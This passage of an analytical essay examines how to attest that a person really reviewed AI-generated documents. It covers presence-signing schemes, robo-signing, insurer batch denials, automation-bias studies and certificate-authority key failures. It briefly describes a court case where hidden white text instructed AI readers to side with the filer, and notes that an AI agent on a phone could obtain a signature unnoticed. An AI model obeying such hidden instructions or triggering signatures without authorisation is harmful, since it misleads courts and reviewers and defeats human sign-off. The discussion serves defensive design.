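Professional standing needs its own check. A registration number proves little, because it may be public. The false court transcripts in Arbuckle v Tanner carried a real transcriber's number. As in the domain check, the attester could send a random code to the address that the regulator holds for the pharmacist. Only someone who receives mail or email there can return it. A scheme might permit only two methods, this one and an in-person identity check, and require a check of the regulator's register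 with each. It should recheck the register often, since a regulator may suspend a pharmacist at any time.

The register could also list which attesters may use each professional's name, as CAA does for domains. If the transcriber's register had worked this way and the lawyers' software had consulted it, the false transcripts would have stood out. CAA's faults suggest that every attester needs a unique name, that the regulator should date and sign each entry, and that a misspelled entry should authorise nobody. Even a perfect register would only establish that someone may practise as a pharmacist, and finding mistakes in AI-written letters may take other skills.

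### A-Tag: signing while a person holds the phone

An attester can do all of this and still not know whether the pharmacist was present when the key signed a letter. Gharib, Burns and Zizi (2026), in *A-Tag*, propose a way to tie a signature to a living person's presence. All three work for Aerendir Mobile, the vendor. The design works like this:

1. The phone computes the hash of the file.
2. Its motion sensors record for one second. Even a still hand makes tiny involuntary movements, which come from the nerves and muscles, and software judges whether the movements came from a living person.
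3. If they did, a key in the phone's secure hardware signs the hash, an identifier for the installed app, and a counter that goes up with each signature.
4. The app combines these into a tag for the file. The tag contains no motion data, so whoever verifies it has to trust that the check took place.

A server keeps an append-only log of registered and revoked keys. It regularly publishes a summary of the log on a blockchain, so it can't show different people different versions without leaving evidence. Anyone verifying a tag must ask the server whether the key is still valid. The log lists only keys, so a pharmacist could not use it to find letters that someone else tagged with their phone.

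Gharib and colleagues consider forged signatures, stolen keys, fake registrations, replayed tags and a dishonest server, and offer proofs of security against many of these threats. The proofs rest on the large assumption that the attacker cannot tamper with the app or feed it false sensor readings. The secure hardware protects the key, but the app decides whether a person is present. Malware that took over the app could therefore obtain signatures with nobody present, even though malware is one of the threats that motivated the design.

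AI agents create a further problem for the design, because the motion check doesn't ask the person to do anything. If an agent on the phone requested a tag while the pharmacist was reading messages, the check would presumably detect a living hand and approve the request. It establishes only that a person is there, although Gharib and colleagues describe a tag as evidence that a person authorised the signature.

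The treatment of replay is also inconsistent. In the list of attacks, verifiers reject old counters, but in the protocol they do not check the counter. An old tag would therefore keep working for an unchanged letter until someone revoked the key. This is harmless if the review is still good, but the hospital could not use the counter to make a review expire.

Most of the tests were on images. Websites often shrink or crop pictures, which changes the hash, so A-Tag can also compare a picture's general appearance with the original. Gharib and colleagues tested this on 10,000 photographs and altered copies of them, and correctly matched 99.7% of the copies with almost no false matches. This feature would be dangerous for a scanned letter, because a changed dose might barely alter the picture, so the hospital should accept only an exact match of the hash. Tagging took between 1.1 and 1.4 seconds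 in total on an iPhone 14 Pro and a Pixel 6, mostly to record motion.

None of these tests measured how well the motion check recognises people. For that, Gharib and colleagues cite an anonymous preprint, which reports that the check wrongly accepted 0.015% of 61,000 attempts on Android and none of 40,000 on iPhones. The app allows ten requests a minute. At that rate, an attacker whose fakes were only as good as those in the Android test would succeed about once every 11 hours. Better fakes would succeed more often, and Gharib and colleagues leave stronger protection against advanced attacks on the sensors to future work.

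They state that a tag doesn't identify the person, give the time, or show that anyone reviewed or understood the file. In the hospital's sample attestation, A-Tag could supply the hash and the signature. The identities of the reviewer and attester, the time, and the scope of the check would have to come from elsewhere, and the signature would have to cover them.

### Security keys and personhood credentials

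A hardware security key is a small device that holds a private key and can require a touch before it signs. Gharib and colleagues object that a touch is only a crude sign of human presence, and a mechanical finger could supply one. I still expect the touch to be more useful than the motion check in a hospital, because people rarely touch the device by accident.

The hospital can also check the register and then hand over the device in person, which ties the device to a named pharmacist. The hospital should require a touch on the device for every letter, not only at login.

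A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real and distinct person, ideally without revealing who they are. Worldcoin, for instance, scans people's irises so that nobody can enrol twice. Such a credential could stop one person from posing as a hundred reviewers on a platform with anonymous reviewers. It could also help show that two different people approved a face match, as the EU AI Act requires. But Gharib and colleagues point out that these systems don't tie the person to individual signatures. Someone could enrol once and lend the credential to a colleague or an AI agent. A hospital that already knows its pharmacists would gain little from personhood credentials.

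| Method | Identifies the reviewer | Shows presence at each signature | Shows professional standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security key issued in person | Yes, unless the reviewer lends it | Partly, if each signature needs a touch | Only if the hospital checks the register |
| A-Tag | No | Yes, if nobody has tampered with the app or fooled the sensors | No |
| Personhood credential | No, only that the holder is a distinct person | No | No |

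Proof of presence makes it harder to sign in bulk. At 200 milliseconds per signature, a program with unrestricted access to a key could sign 1,000 benefits letters in under four minutes. With A-Tag's limit of ten requests a minute, someone would have to hold the phone for 100 minutes. Properly checking the listed items in those letters would take a caseworker about 83 hours, so one who skipped the checks and just held the phone would still save more than 80 hours.

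## Making the review happen before the signature

Someone who uses the phone to sign without reading the letters would be repeating what employees of US mortgage companies did in the late 2000s. Those employees signed thousands of sworn statements without knowing whether most of the content was true, and their employers used the statements in court to foreclose on people's homes.

### Robo-signing

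In many US states, a lender has to go to court to take the home of a borrower who has stopped paying. It can often avoid a trial by filing an affidavit (a sworn written statement) about the loan and the amount due. The signer is supposed to know the facts and to sign in front of a notary, who confirms that the named person signed.

Jeffrey Stephan signed affidavits and other foreclosure papers for GMAC Mortgage. In the *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), taken for a case in Maine, he said he signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, or about 400 a day. He compared the main figures in each affidavit with the company's computer system, and looked at the borrower's name and his own authority to sign. He did not read every paragraph. The Maine affidavit stated that a true copy of the loan note was attached, but Stephan's practice was to sign without checking the attachments. His staff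 then took the papers to a notary, who had not seen him sign.

Four hundred documents in an eight-hour day leave 72 seconds for each. Stephan thought that an affidavit asking for judgment without trial took him five to ten minutes. He may have spent less on other documents, but even 100 of these affidavits, at five minutes each, would have filled the whole day.

GMAC did not pay Stephan by volume, and he believed he was following company policy. He relied on outside lawyers to make the affidavits accurate, while his staff filled in blanks and stamped his name without verifying the contents. ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal* describes signers at other lenders who also relied on others to check the documents. Beth Ann Cottrell of Chase testified to "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge". Erica Johnson-Seck of OneWest Bank spent no more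 than 30 seconds on each document and left the vetting to a contractor.

Some signers did worse than Stephan. A lawyer for homeowners gathered 150 depositions from bank employees, several of whom admitted they had known they were lying, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *'Robo-signers' were no experts*. Others could not define the word "affidavit". Stephan's practice is closer to checkbox verification. He did check something, but the affidavit stated far more than he had checked. If it had stated only "I compared the balance, interest and late charges with our computer system", it would have been true, and a judge could have decided whether that was enough.

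The banks soon acknowledged that people had signed thousands of affidavits without reviewing their accuracy, according to the State of Connecticut, and several suspended foreclosures. They still maintained that nobody had wrongly lost a home. "We're not evicting people who deserve to stay in their house," said Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase. Dimon may have been right about many borrowers, who had stopped paying. This would help explain why the practice lasted so long, since an unread affidavit does no visible damage when its claim is correct.

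In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers, the companies that collect payments and handle foreclosures, settled with the federal government and 49 states for $25 billion. The settlement covered false affidavits, deception over changes to loan terms, and improper papers in bankruptcy courts, among other violations, according to the US housing department's release *Federal Government and State Attorneys General Reach $25 Billion Agreement* (HUD, 2012).

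Borrowers' lawyers uncovered robo-signing by questioning the signers under oath, but a family doctor cannot question a hospital's pharmacist that way. Counting signatures might have raised suspicion sooner. About six notaries in Stephan's department logged what they notarised, and an outsider with access to those logs would have seen how fast he was signing.

### Cigna's batch denials

The US health insurer Cigna uses a system called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) to compare each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepts for particular illnesses. If a claim does not match, the system sends it to a company doctor to deny. In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported, from internal documents, that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to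 submit 50 at a time. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in two months, which would have taken about 40 hours at the reported average.

Insurance rules in many states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds, so the doctor's signature on the denial letter matters. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, received such a letter about a $350 blood test for vitamin D deficiency, although the test had confirmed the deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found that the test had been justified, and Cigna paid. Cigna estimated that 5% of people would appeal, which would leave about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials without a second look.

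Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing that sets out both sides' positions, Cigna also disputes the 1.2-second figure. Cigna says a doctor looks at the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. It argues that doctors can do this efficiently because the coverage policies are already based on medical research.

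That argument may justify the list. But if the policy settles the matter, the list determines the decision and the patient learns nothing more from the doctor's signature. The signature is useful only if the doctor sometimes disagrees, which an insurer could show by publishing how often its doctors approve claims that the system has flagged.

The courts have not settled what the doctors did. In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed the plaintiffs' claim for benefits under their health plans, but let claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition proceed. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that the judge cited Cigna's requirement that a human doctor evaluate the need for care. Two named plaintiffs remained by August 2026, when both sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines*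 (2026). Under its proposed schedule, the plaintiffs would ask on 29 October 2026 to represent a wider class of patients. An earlier order had set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

Pressure for speed can also drive out the reviewers who do read the files. Rucker and Armstrong (2024), in *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her to Review Patients'*, describe Debby Day, who worked for Cigna for nearly 15 years. Day kept finding mistakes in files that nurses had prepared, such as the wrong name, body part or disease. In one case, a nurse had listed a mother as the patient instead of her newborn, who needed an epilepsy evaluation, and Day's correction prevented an almost certain denial. Day said her bosses did not want to hear about the mistakes, put her on a performance plan and told her to work faster. A scorecard that counted cases would have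 ranked her below a faster colleague, even though her signature was more reliable.

### A thousand outputs

*LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of 122 studies of accountability for language models, distinguishes ceremonial review, which is formal sign-off, from substantive review, in which the reviewer questions the evidence, the uncertainty and the reasoning. The surveyed studies warn repeatedly that substantive review decays into ceremonial review when reviewers have too much to read or when the AI's text is fluent enough.

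Adding reading time to the calculation for the hospital's letters shows the damage from that decay. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs, 50 of them wrong, and each output takes five minutes to read. As before, the reviewer catches 80% of the errors in whatever they read and signs everything else.

| Share read | Reading time | Errors caught | Wrong outputs among those signed |
|---|---|---|---|
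| All | 83 hours | 40 | 10 of 960 (1.0%) |
| A fifth | 17 hours | 8 | 42 of 992 (4.2%) |
| None | 0 hours | 0 | 50 of 1,000 (5.0%) |

The signatures again look the same in every row, but a reviewer who reads only a fifth of the material leaves an error rate more than four times as high as one who reads all of it.

The reviewer in the middle row is the hardest to detect, because they have found eight real errors and can describe each one to an auditor. The auditor could compare those eight with the 40 that a full reading should find, as with the benefits letters, or check whether the reviewer catches known mistakes that the attester has planted in the queue.

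### How many errors a reader catches

The 80% in the example is an assumption, and experiments suggest that it may be generous. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. People with AI help did better than people alone, but on average they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone. The losses were concentrated in tasks that required a decision, as review does. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the person outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed the person.

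Those experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and most tested older kinds of AI. Language models also explain their answers in confident prose. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had taken 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT that they were free to ignore. For one of the two groups, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. That group averaged 73% for diagnostic accuracy, against 85% for the other, a gap of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Since only half of that group's recommendations contained errors, the effect on those cases was probably about twice as large.

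A larger study found the same pattern in ordinary people. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people, across three experiments, puzzles whose obvious answer is wrong. Some participants could consult an AI assistant, which the researchers had secretly set to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher when the assistant was right, and about 15 points lower when it was wrong, than it was without AI. In a later experiment, the researchers paid people for correct answers and told them how they had done, but faulty advice still lowered accuracy.

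Neither experiment reproduces an attester's workplace. The participants had to solve a problem, and nobody had told them to look for the AI's mistakes. A pharmacist who knows to look for them may do better. But the doctors had six cases, and the pharmacist may have two hundred letters on an ordinary day, with no researcher watching. Chaturvedi and colleagues found that most evaluations of human oversight took place under simulated conditions, so the catch rate in real use is largely unknown, and an attester who wants to claim 80% will have to measure it.

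### What stronger models change

A better model makes fewer mistakes, which is good for the patient, but the reviewer has to read longer to find each one. Suppose only 5 of the 1,000 outputs are wrong. Someone who spends 83 hours reading them all and catches 80% of the errors finds four, or one every 21 hours, compared with one every two hours in the original example.

People also get worse at finding things that are rarely there. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked participants to look for objects in cluttered images, much as airport screeners do. Participants missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Searching an image is not the same as checking a letter, but long stretches without an error could plausibly make a reader more likely to miss the next one.

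Reviewers may also reasonably decide that a good system needs less attention. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess job applications with help from AI systems of different quality. Recruiters with the better system spent less time and effort on the applications and assessed them less accurately than recruiters with the worse system.

The errors that remain are harder to see. A case from the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that most web servers use, shows how experts can miss one. Linux developers already attest to reviews with a line reading "Reviewed-by" and a name, which states that the person carried out a technical review but does not guarantee that the code works. *Supporting Kernel Development with Large Language Models* (Corbet, 2025) reports that in June 2025 the developer Sasha Levin told a conference that a language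 model had written an entire change that Linux had accepted under his name. Levin had reviewed and tested the change. Steven Rostedt, the maintainer who accepted it, complained that nobody had told him where it came from. The model had also removed an annotation that can affect the program's speed, and neither man had noticed the removal.

The fault was small, and nobody had approved anything without reviewing it. But a maintainer who sees an expert delete a line may assume the expert had a reason, and that assumption fails when a model deleted it. An attester should therefore tell reviewers which parts of a document an AI system produced.

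Reviewers can now pass the reading to another AI system too. This may work well. If the second system catches 80% of the errors, the relying party again gets 10 wrong outputs among 960, and the system's accuracy doesn't drop at the end of a shift. But the second system may share the first one's weaknesses. Suppose half of the 50 errors come from a misunderstanding common to both systems, and the second catches none of those and 80% of the rest. It then finds 20 errors, and 30 of the 980 signed outputs are wrong (3.1%).

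Hidden text is a further risk. Hopkins describes Elliott v New York Bariatric Group, a Connecticut case in which a self-represented man hid tiny white text in his court filings, mostly instructions for any AI system reading them to agree with him. The attempt failed because the court was not using AI to decide the matter. A reviewer who asks an AI system whether a document is sound could be relying on an answer determined by instructions hidden in that document.

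In all these cases, an attestation that a person checked the output is false, even if the output is right. The attester could instead truthfully say that a named AI system checked the output and a person looked at whatever it flagged. Some relying parties might prefer this, but they need to know which kind of check they are getting.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms, and argues that requiring human review can make matters worse. Green cites evidence that people are poor at this job because they defer to bad advice, override good advice and cannot reliably tell one from the other. He argues that a rule that depends on them therefore gives a false sense of security. It also lets an agency adopt a faulty or controversial system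 by pointing to the person who will supervise it. If the system then does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that person.

The hospital could fall into this pattern. It might accept a drafting system that gets doses wrong in 5% of letters only because a pharmacist signs each one. When a wrong dose reaches a patient, people can use the attestation to blame the pharmacist rather than whoever chose the system or set the daily quota. More secure signatures would make this worse, since the pharmacist could no longer deny having signed.

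The best reply is that imperfect review can still prevent a lot of harm. In the example above, a full reading stops 40 of the 50 errors. Repealing a review requirement would not by itself make the hospital give up the system, which it might then use with no reviewer. Review also produces information. If pharmacists report 40 wrong doses in every thousand letters, the hospital can no longer say it did not know, and it has grounds to fix the system or switch it off.

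This reply works only for reviewers who actually read the output, so much of the disagreement is a question of measurement. Green's proposal allows for measurement because it would require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using it at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the case. An attester could provide that evidence by testing its reviewers first and publishing the share of errors they catch, but Green's objection applies in full to an attester that skips the test.

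No catch rate can meet the first condition. A caseworker can correct the award in a letter but cannot record on the attestation form that the city should not be using AI for housing benefit.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

One way to stop reviewers from deferring to an AI system is to hide its answer until they have given their own. DOCUEVAL, a document evaluation tool from the Australian research agency CSIRO, requires reviewers to complete their own evaluation before they can see the AI's (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025). It then shows the two side by side and highlights the differences. For each criterion, it gives the AI's justification with excerpts from the document, so that the reviewer can verify a point without redoing the whole evaluation.

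Zhang and colleagues demonstrated the tool on a single simulated review of a research paper and did not test whether people who use it catch more errors. Others have tested the underlying idea, with mixed results. In *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people made choices about nutrition with an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Designs that forced people to think, including one that asked for their own answer first, reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than showing the AI's explanation did. People gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so an attester should expect complaints about them.

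*Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of specialists, is less encouraging. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues asked 19 veterinary radiologists to read X-rays with AI help. Those who had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether or not it was right, and were no better at telling good advice from bad. The extra step did not make them slower.

For the city office, judging first would mean that the caseworker calculates the award from the payslip before seeing the AI's draft. If they enter €500 and the draft has €425, the software flags the mismatch, so noticing it no longer depends on anyone's alertness. The office also gets a record of an answer entered before the AI's was visible. This works for items with short answers, such as a dose, a date or an amount, but it would not work for the prose of a letter, which the caseworker would have to write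 first. A caseworker could still copy the €500 from another AI system.

The explanations that DOCUEVAL supplies could help or mislead a reviewer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran an experiment in which 308 people answered questions with a language model's help. Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers from the model, while sources made them rely less on the wrong ones. It is therefore probably better to put the payslip beside the draft than the AI's reasons for its figure.

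### Required findings

The benefits attestation that listed the items checked and the faults found has a weakness, because reporting a fault takes longer than reporting none. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of this kind of extra work in *Bias in the Loop*, where 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in a labelling task. Some only had to flag a wrong suggestion, while others also had to correct it. Those who had to correct errors engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than people who favoured it.

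The office can reduce this problem by requiring the same work for every letter. If caseworkers always have to enter the recalculated award on the form, they save no work by overlooking a mistake. Requiring them to report a set number of faults would be a bad idea, because a caseworker who honestly found none would have to invent some.

### Caps on volume

Software could cap how many attestations a reviewer may sign in a day. If a proper check takes five minutes, a reviewer can check at most 96 letters in eight hours, even without a break, so the software could refuse the 97th. Under such a cap, Stephan could not have signed 400 documents a day.

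US laboratory rules already limit people who examine cervical smears for signs of cancer to 100 slides in 24 hours, and they forbid using that limit as a performance target. Cigna, by contrast, gave its doctors monthly scorecards showing how quickly they had cleared their cases.

There seems to be no controlled test of whether a cap makes reviewers of AI outputs catch more errors. It cannot make them read, since someone can approve 96 letters in two minutes and spend the rest of the day on something else. But it does stop employers from demanding an impossible number of reviews. Employers will resist a cap because it exposes how much time checking takes. Hopkins gives the example of a tool that saves ten minutes of drafting but whose output takes an experienced colleague fifteen minutes to check.

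If the office has only 17 hours to read its 1,000 letters, it should sign only the letters somebody has read. The reviewer reads 200, catches 8 of the 10 errors in them and signs the remaining 192, of which 2 are wrong (1.0%). The other 800 go out unsigned, and 40 of those are wrong (5.0%). The total number of errors would be the same if the reviewer had signed all 992, but a recipient can now tell which letters to treat with more caution.

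### A second reviewer

A second reader helps a great deal if both people read everything and miss different errors. The first leaves 10 wrong outputs out of 960, and the second catches 8 of those, so 2 of 952 remain (0.2%). This is the best case, because errors that are hard for one pharmacist to see are likely to be hard for another.

It also assumes that neither reviewer becomes careless because there is a second one. Each may relax, believing the other is reading, as Stephan, his staff and the lawyers seem to have done. If both read only a random fifth, about 35 of the 985 signed outputs are wrong (3.6%). One person who reads everything does far better than that, with about half the work of two people reading everything.

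There is little evidence on second reviewers for AI-written documents, but van Terheyden's appeal suggests choosing one from outside the organization. A second doctor at Cigna upheld the first doctor's decision, and a reviewer at another company overturned it. The hospital could likewise send some letters to a pharmacist elsewhere, who would not know whether anyone had already reviewed them or what that reviewer had concluded.

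## Signing the right output and protecting the signing key

Even if a pharmacist checks every dose in a letter and a second pharmacist at another hospital confirms the check, the family doctor can still receive a different letter. Someone may have edited the text after the approval or attached the approval to an older draft, or an intruder may have signed a letter that neither pharmacist saw. CAs have had similar failures, and one of the worst came to light only in October 2026.

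### The intruder at DigiNotar

DigiNotar was a Dutch CA that sold ordinary website certificates, government-accredited certificates and qualified certificates for signatures. On 17 June 2011 an intruder broke into its outward-facing web servers, then moved through the office systems and on 1 July reached Secure-net, the internal network that held the company's eight CA systems. *DigiNotar hack details revealed by Dutch government* (2012) describes this route, citing the final report of Fox-IT, the security company that investigated for the Dutch government.

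DigiNotar had divided its network into 24 segments, which should have slowed the intruder down. But according to Fox-IT's report, as quoted by CIO, it did not strictly enforce the divisions, and its firewall had many exceptions that let traffic pass between segments. SC Magazine reported that the most critical servers lacked software updates and antivirus protection, and that an attacker could easily guess their passwords by brute force.

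The DigiNotar intruder issued 531 false certificates, including one that covered every address under google.com. Someone who controls a certificate authority's systems can make them sign anything without copying the keys. With the Google certificate, anyone able to intercept a connection could pose as Google and read the traffic. *Analysis of 'Operation Black Tulip'*, from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, says eavesdroppers used the false certificates against people in Iran for two months. The attack may have compromised up to 300,000 Iranian users, according to iTnews' *DigiNotar investigators uncover woeful security*.

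DigiNotar kept quiet about the break-in. It detected the intrusion on 19 July, according to International Business Times' *DigiNotar Hackers Used 'Advanced Tools' for Intrusion, Report Says*, although l33tdawg (2011), in *Operation Black Tulip*, puts the discovery a month earlier. The public learned of the Google certificate on 29 August, at least 41 days after DigiNotar detected the intrusion, and DigiNotar revoked the certificate that evening. The company had filed for bankruptcy by 20 September, according to a news report listed in CCDCOE's *DigiNotar (2011)*.

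Somebody had also deleted parts of the logs that would have shown how the false signatures were made. Without them, investigators could count the false certificates they found but could not easily rule out others. A hospital should therefore copy each attestation, at the moment of signing, to a separate machine where the signing system can add records but not change or delete them. If an intruder then uses a pharmacist's key, the hospital can at least list what was signed with it.

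### Two keys with one label

eMudhra, an Indian CA, had a signing key failure that involved no intruder. On 30 April 2025 it held a key ceremony, the scripted and witnessed procedure in which a CA creates its signing keys. The keys were for new intermediate CAs, and eMudhra intended to move them to data centres in the US and Europe for customers who wanted their data kept there.

Because of that plan, eMudhra approved a change to its usual ceremony. The new script created each key inside a hardware security module (HSM), a device that stores keys and signs with them. To rehearse the move, it then encrypted the key for transport, decrypted it and put it back. According to the company's explanations, quoted in *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident* (Hochstein, 2026), a fault in the script damaged the keys that it put back, leaving each of eight intermediates with two key objects under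 the same label, one sound and one defective. Staff then made the certificates from the defective keys.

eMudhra's root signed these certificates. Another CA, Sectigo, received requests based on the same defective keys and signed certificates for them too.

The intermediates used elliptic-curve keys. The private key is a number *d*, and the public key is *d* × *G*, which is a fixed public point *G* added to itself *d* times using the curve's addition rule. Recovering *d* from the public key is impractical when *d* is a random 384-bit number, but the defective private keys were all between 4 and 237, so anyone could compute *G*, 2*G*, 3*G* and so on until the result matched the public key in the certificate.

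In *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, the security researcher Helme (2026) describes recovering all eight private keys on a laptop in less than a second. They were 4, 56, 66, 115, 155, 156, 230 and 237. Helme points out that the certificates looked normal, since a public key made from the number 4 is a valid point on the curve and the certificate passes every structural check. This may explain why a second CA signed the keys without noticing anything wrong.

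Witnesses are supposed to catch mistakes in a ceremony. Under the Baseline Requirements, an auditor must watch a root key ceremony or the CA must film it, and in either case an auditor must then report on it. For an intermediate that the root's owner will run itself, the requirements only recommend a witness or a film. Stricter rules might not have helped here, because an auditor in the room would have seen staff follow an approved script to the end. eMudhra told Google that the participants had created both objects for each CA as planned, and that the company had not understood that the contents differed.

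Someone who read the script beforehand had a better chance of finding the fault. In January 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits spent a week reviewing the ceremony scripts of another organisation, the Calyx Institute. Its report, *Calyx Institute HSM Provisioning Ceremony Scripts* (2026), lists three issues. The most serious was that the scripts did not check factory resets well enough to rule out rogue administrator keys. A witness who watched the scripts run would probably have missed this.

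Hochstein notes that eMudhra made the change to meet a customer's security requirement, and that the faulty step was a test. Neither was a bad idea, but eMudhra ran the test on the keys it was about to use. *How Does a Private Key End Up Being 4?* (shenetworks, 2026) recommends a trial run before the ceremony instead of during it. With throwaway keys on a separate device, the same fault would have done no damage.

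### The failed revocation lists

eMudhra had a chance to find the defective keys within weeks. A CA publishes signed lists of the certificates it has revoked, and software can check each list's signature against the CA's own certificate. On 29 May 2025 eMudhra published lists for six of the new intermediates, and all six failed this check.

Sectigo noticed and emailed a warning on 3 June, but eMudhra's email filter quarantined it. eMudhra saw a second message on 5 June. Its technical staff began investigating early the next morning, and three hours later the company had published lists that passed.

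eMudhra's explanation at the time appears on a public bug tracker, in Mozilla's *eMudhra* (2025). The company blamed an "incorrect CA key configuration" in a manual process and a failure of the second person's check. It has since given a different account, which shenetworks retells. Staff had signed the original lists with the sound keys, and the lists failed because the certificates contained the defective ones. Staff then signed the lists again with the defective keys, and the errors stopped. The key that eMudhra had called incorrect was the good one.

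In response, the company wrote a root-cause analysis, replaced the manual process with an automated one, and arranged for software to verify every new list before publication. Mozilla invited final comments and closed the bug as fixed in July 2025. But the new check compared each list with the certificate, so a list signed with a defective key would pass every time. To find the real fault, somebody had to ask why each of these CAs had two keys.

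### Discovery and exit

On 17 October 2026 a researcher known as Wayne reported the defective keys to eMudhra and the main root programmes. As proof, Wayne had used each of the eight private keys to sign the message "We have a problem here - Wayne". *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) reproduces the message and the signatures. Mozilla received the report at 20:06 UTC and had blocked the intermediate certificates in Firefox by 22:59, according to Jackson in *Compromised eMudhra Intermediate Certificates*. Google blocked them in Chrome that evening, followed by Apple on 19 October and Microsoft on 20 October.

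The main browsers accept only certificates that appear in public logs, and no certificate from these intermediates did, so an attacker could not have fooled those browsers. Much other software checks neither the logs nor the revocation lists.

eMudhra said it had found no evidence of misuse, as Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* (2026) reported. This is less reassuring than it sounds. The intruder at DigiNotar had to pass through the company's servers and left traces there. Anyone who wanted one of eMudhra's keys could have calculated it at home from a public certificate, at any time in more than 17 months, and eMudhra would have had nothing to detect.

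On 22 October, eMudhra (2026) announced that it would leave the global website certificate business. According to Greig's *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* (2026), it had been one of the few Indian CAs whose roots the major browsers trusted. eMudhra estimated that about 30,000 customer certificates needed replacing. Firefox users reported that they could no longer load two Indian government websites, and Mozilla filed their complaints as duplicates of its main bug on the incident, *eMudhra* (2026). eMudhra then appointed KPMG to carry out an outside review (webindia123, *eMudhra appoints KPMG to review digital certificate security incident*, 2026).

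In November eMudhra revoked eight more intermediates, bringing the total to 16. Krčmář's *eMudhra zneplatnila dalších osm mezilehlých certifikátů*, a report on a Czech technology site, traces all the trouble to one Python script that eMudhra used to move keys between HSMs. In the original eight cases, the script had cut each private key down to a single byte. The other eight intermediates used RSA keys instead, and eMudhra found no such weakness in them. But sensitive parts of those keys had passed through an ordinary computer's memory during the move, and the company could not prove that it had handled them safely throughout. Microsoft also withdrew its trust, according to iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens*.

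People could stop trusting an attester's legitimate signatures in the same way. If a hospital cannot show where a pharmacist's key has been, a doctor has little reason to accept anything signed with it, even if no one ever misused the key.

### A genuine camera and an AI-generated pug

The keys at eMudhra were bad. Nikon had to revoke certificates because its cameras would sign things they should not have signed, although nobody had reported a stolen or weak key.

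Nikon launched an authenticity service on its Z6III camera in August 2025, mainly for news organisations and other professionals who need to show that a photograph is real. The camera signed each picture using the C2PA standard. Within weeks a photographer, Adam Horshack, found a fault in the multiple exposure mode, which merges several pictures into one. The camera could combine an unsigned picture with a new exposure and sign the result.

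Horshack then got a signature for an image with no photograph in it. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes the method. Horshack used AI to generate a picture of a pug flying a plane and converted it to Nikon's raw file format. He used a second Z6III, which did not have the signing feature, to put the picture into a file that the signing camera would accept. He then used the multiple exposure mode, and the camera signed an exact digital copy of the AI-generated picture.

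Nikon suspended the service, which stopped photographers from installing new certificates but did not affect those already in cameras. It later confirmed that it would revoke every certificate issued for the service, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Even so, some websites that check such signatures continued to accept the false images, according to heise online's *Photo news*.

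A hospital's signing equipment has the same weak point. A small security key with no screen signs whatever hash the computer sends it. If malware displays a letter with a dose of 5 mg but sends the key the hash of a letter with a dose of 50 mg, the pharmacist touches the key and signs the wrong letter. This can happen even with a genuine key and a genuine pharmacist who carefully checked the displayed dose.

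### The uncorrected brief

Even without malware, the version of a document that gets submitted may not be the one a person reviewed. In the Florida case of JMOR v Artist Alley, which Hopkins describes, a lawyer said he had corrected a draft written with AI, but the uncorrected version reached the court.

If the lawyer's account is right, the review took place but didn't protect anyone, because the judge received the uncorrected file. An attestation that said "I reviewed and corrected the brief" would not have shown which file it described, since both files were "the brief", much as both of eMudhra's key objects had the same label. With a signed record containing the hash of the corrected file, the filing software could have refused the other version, and the judge could have seen evidence that a corrected version existed before the filing date.

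### Tying the attestation to the text

These failures suggest a procedure for the hospital's letters:

1. The software turns the draft into a finished file, displays that file to the pharmacist and computes the hash of exactly those bytes.
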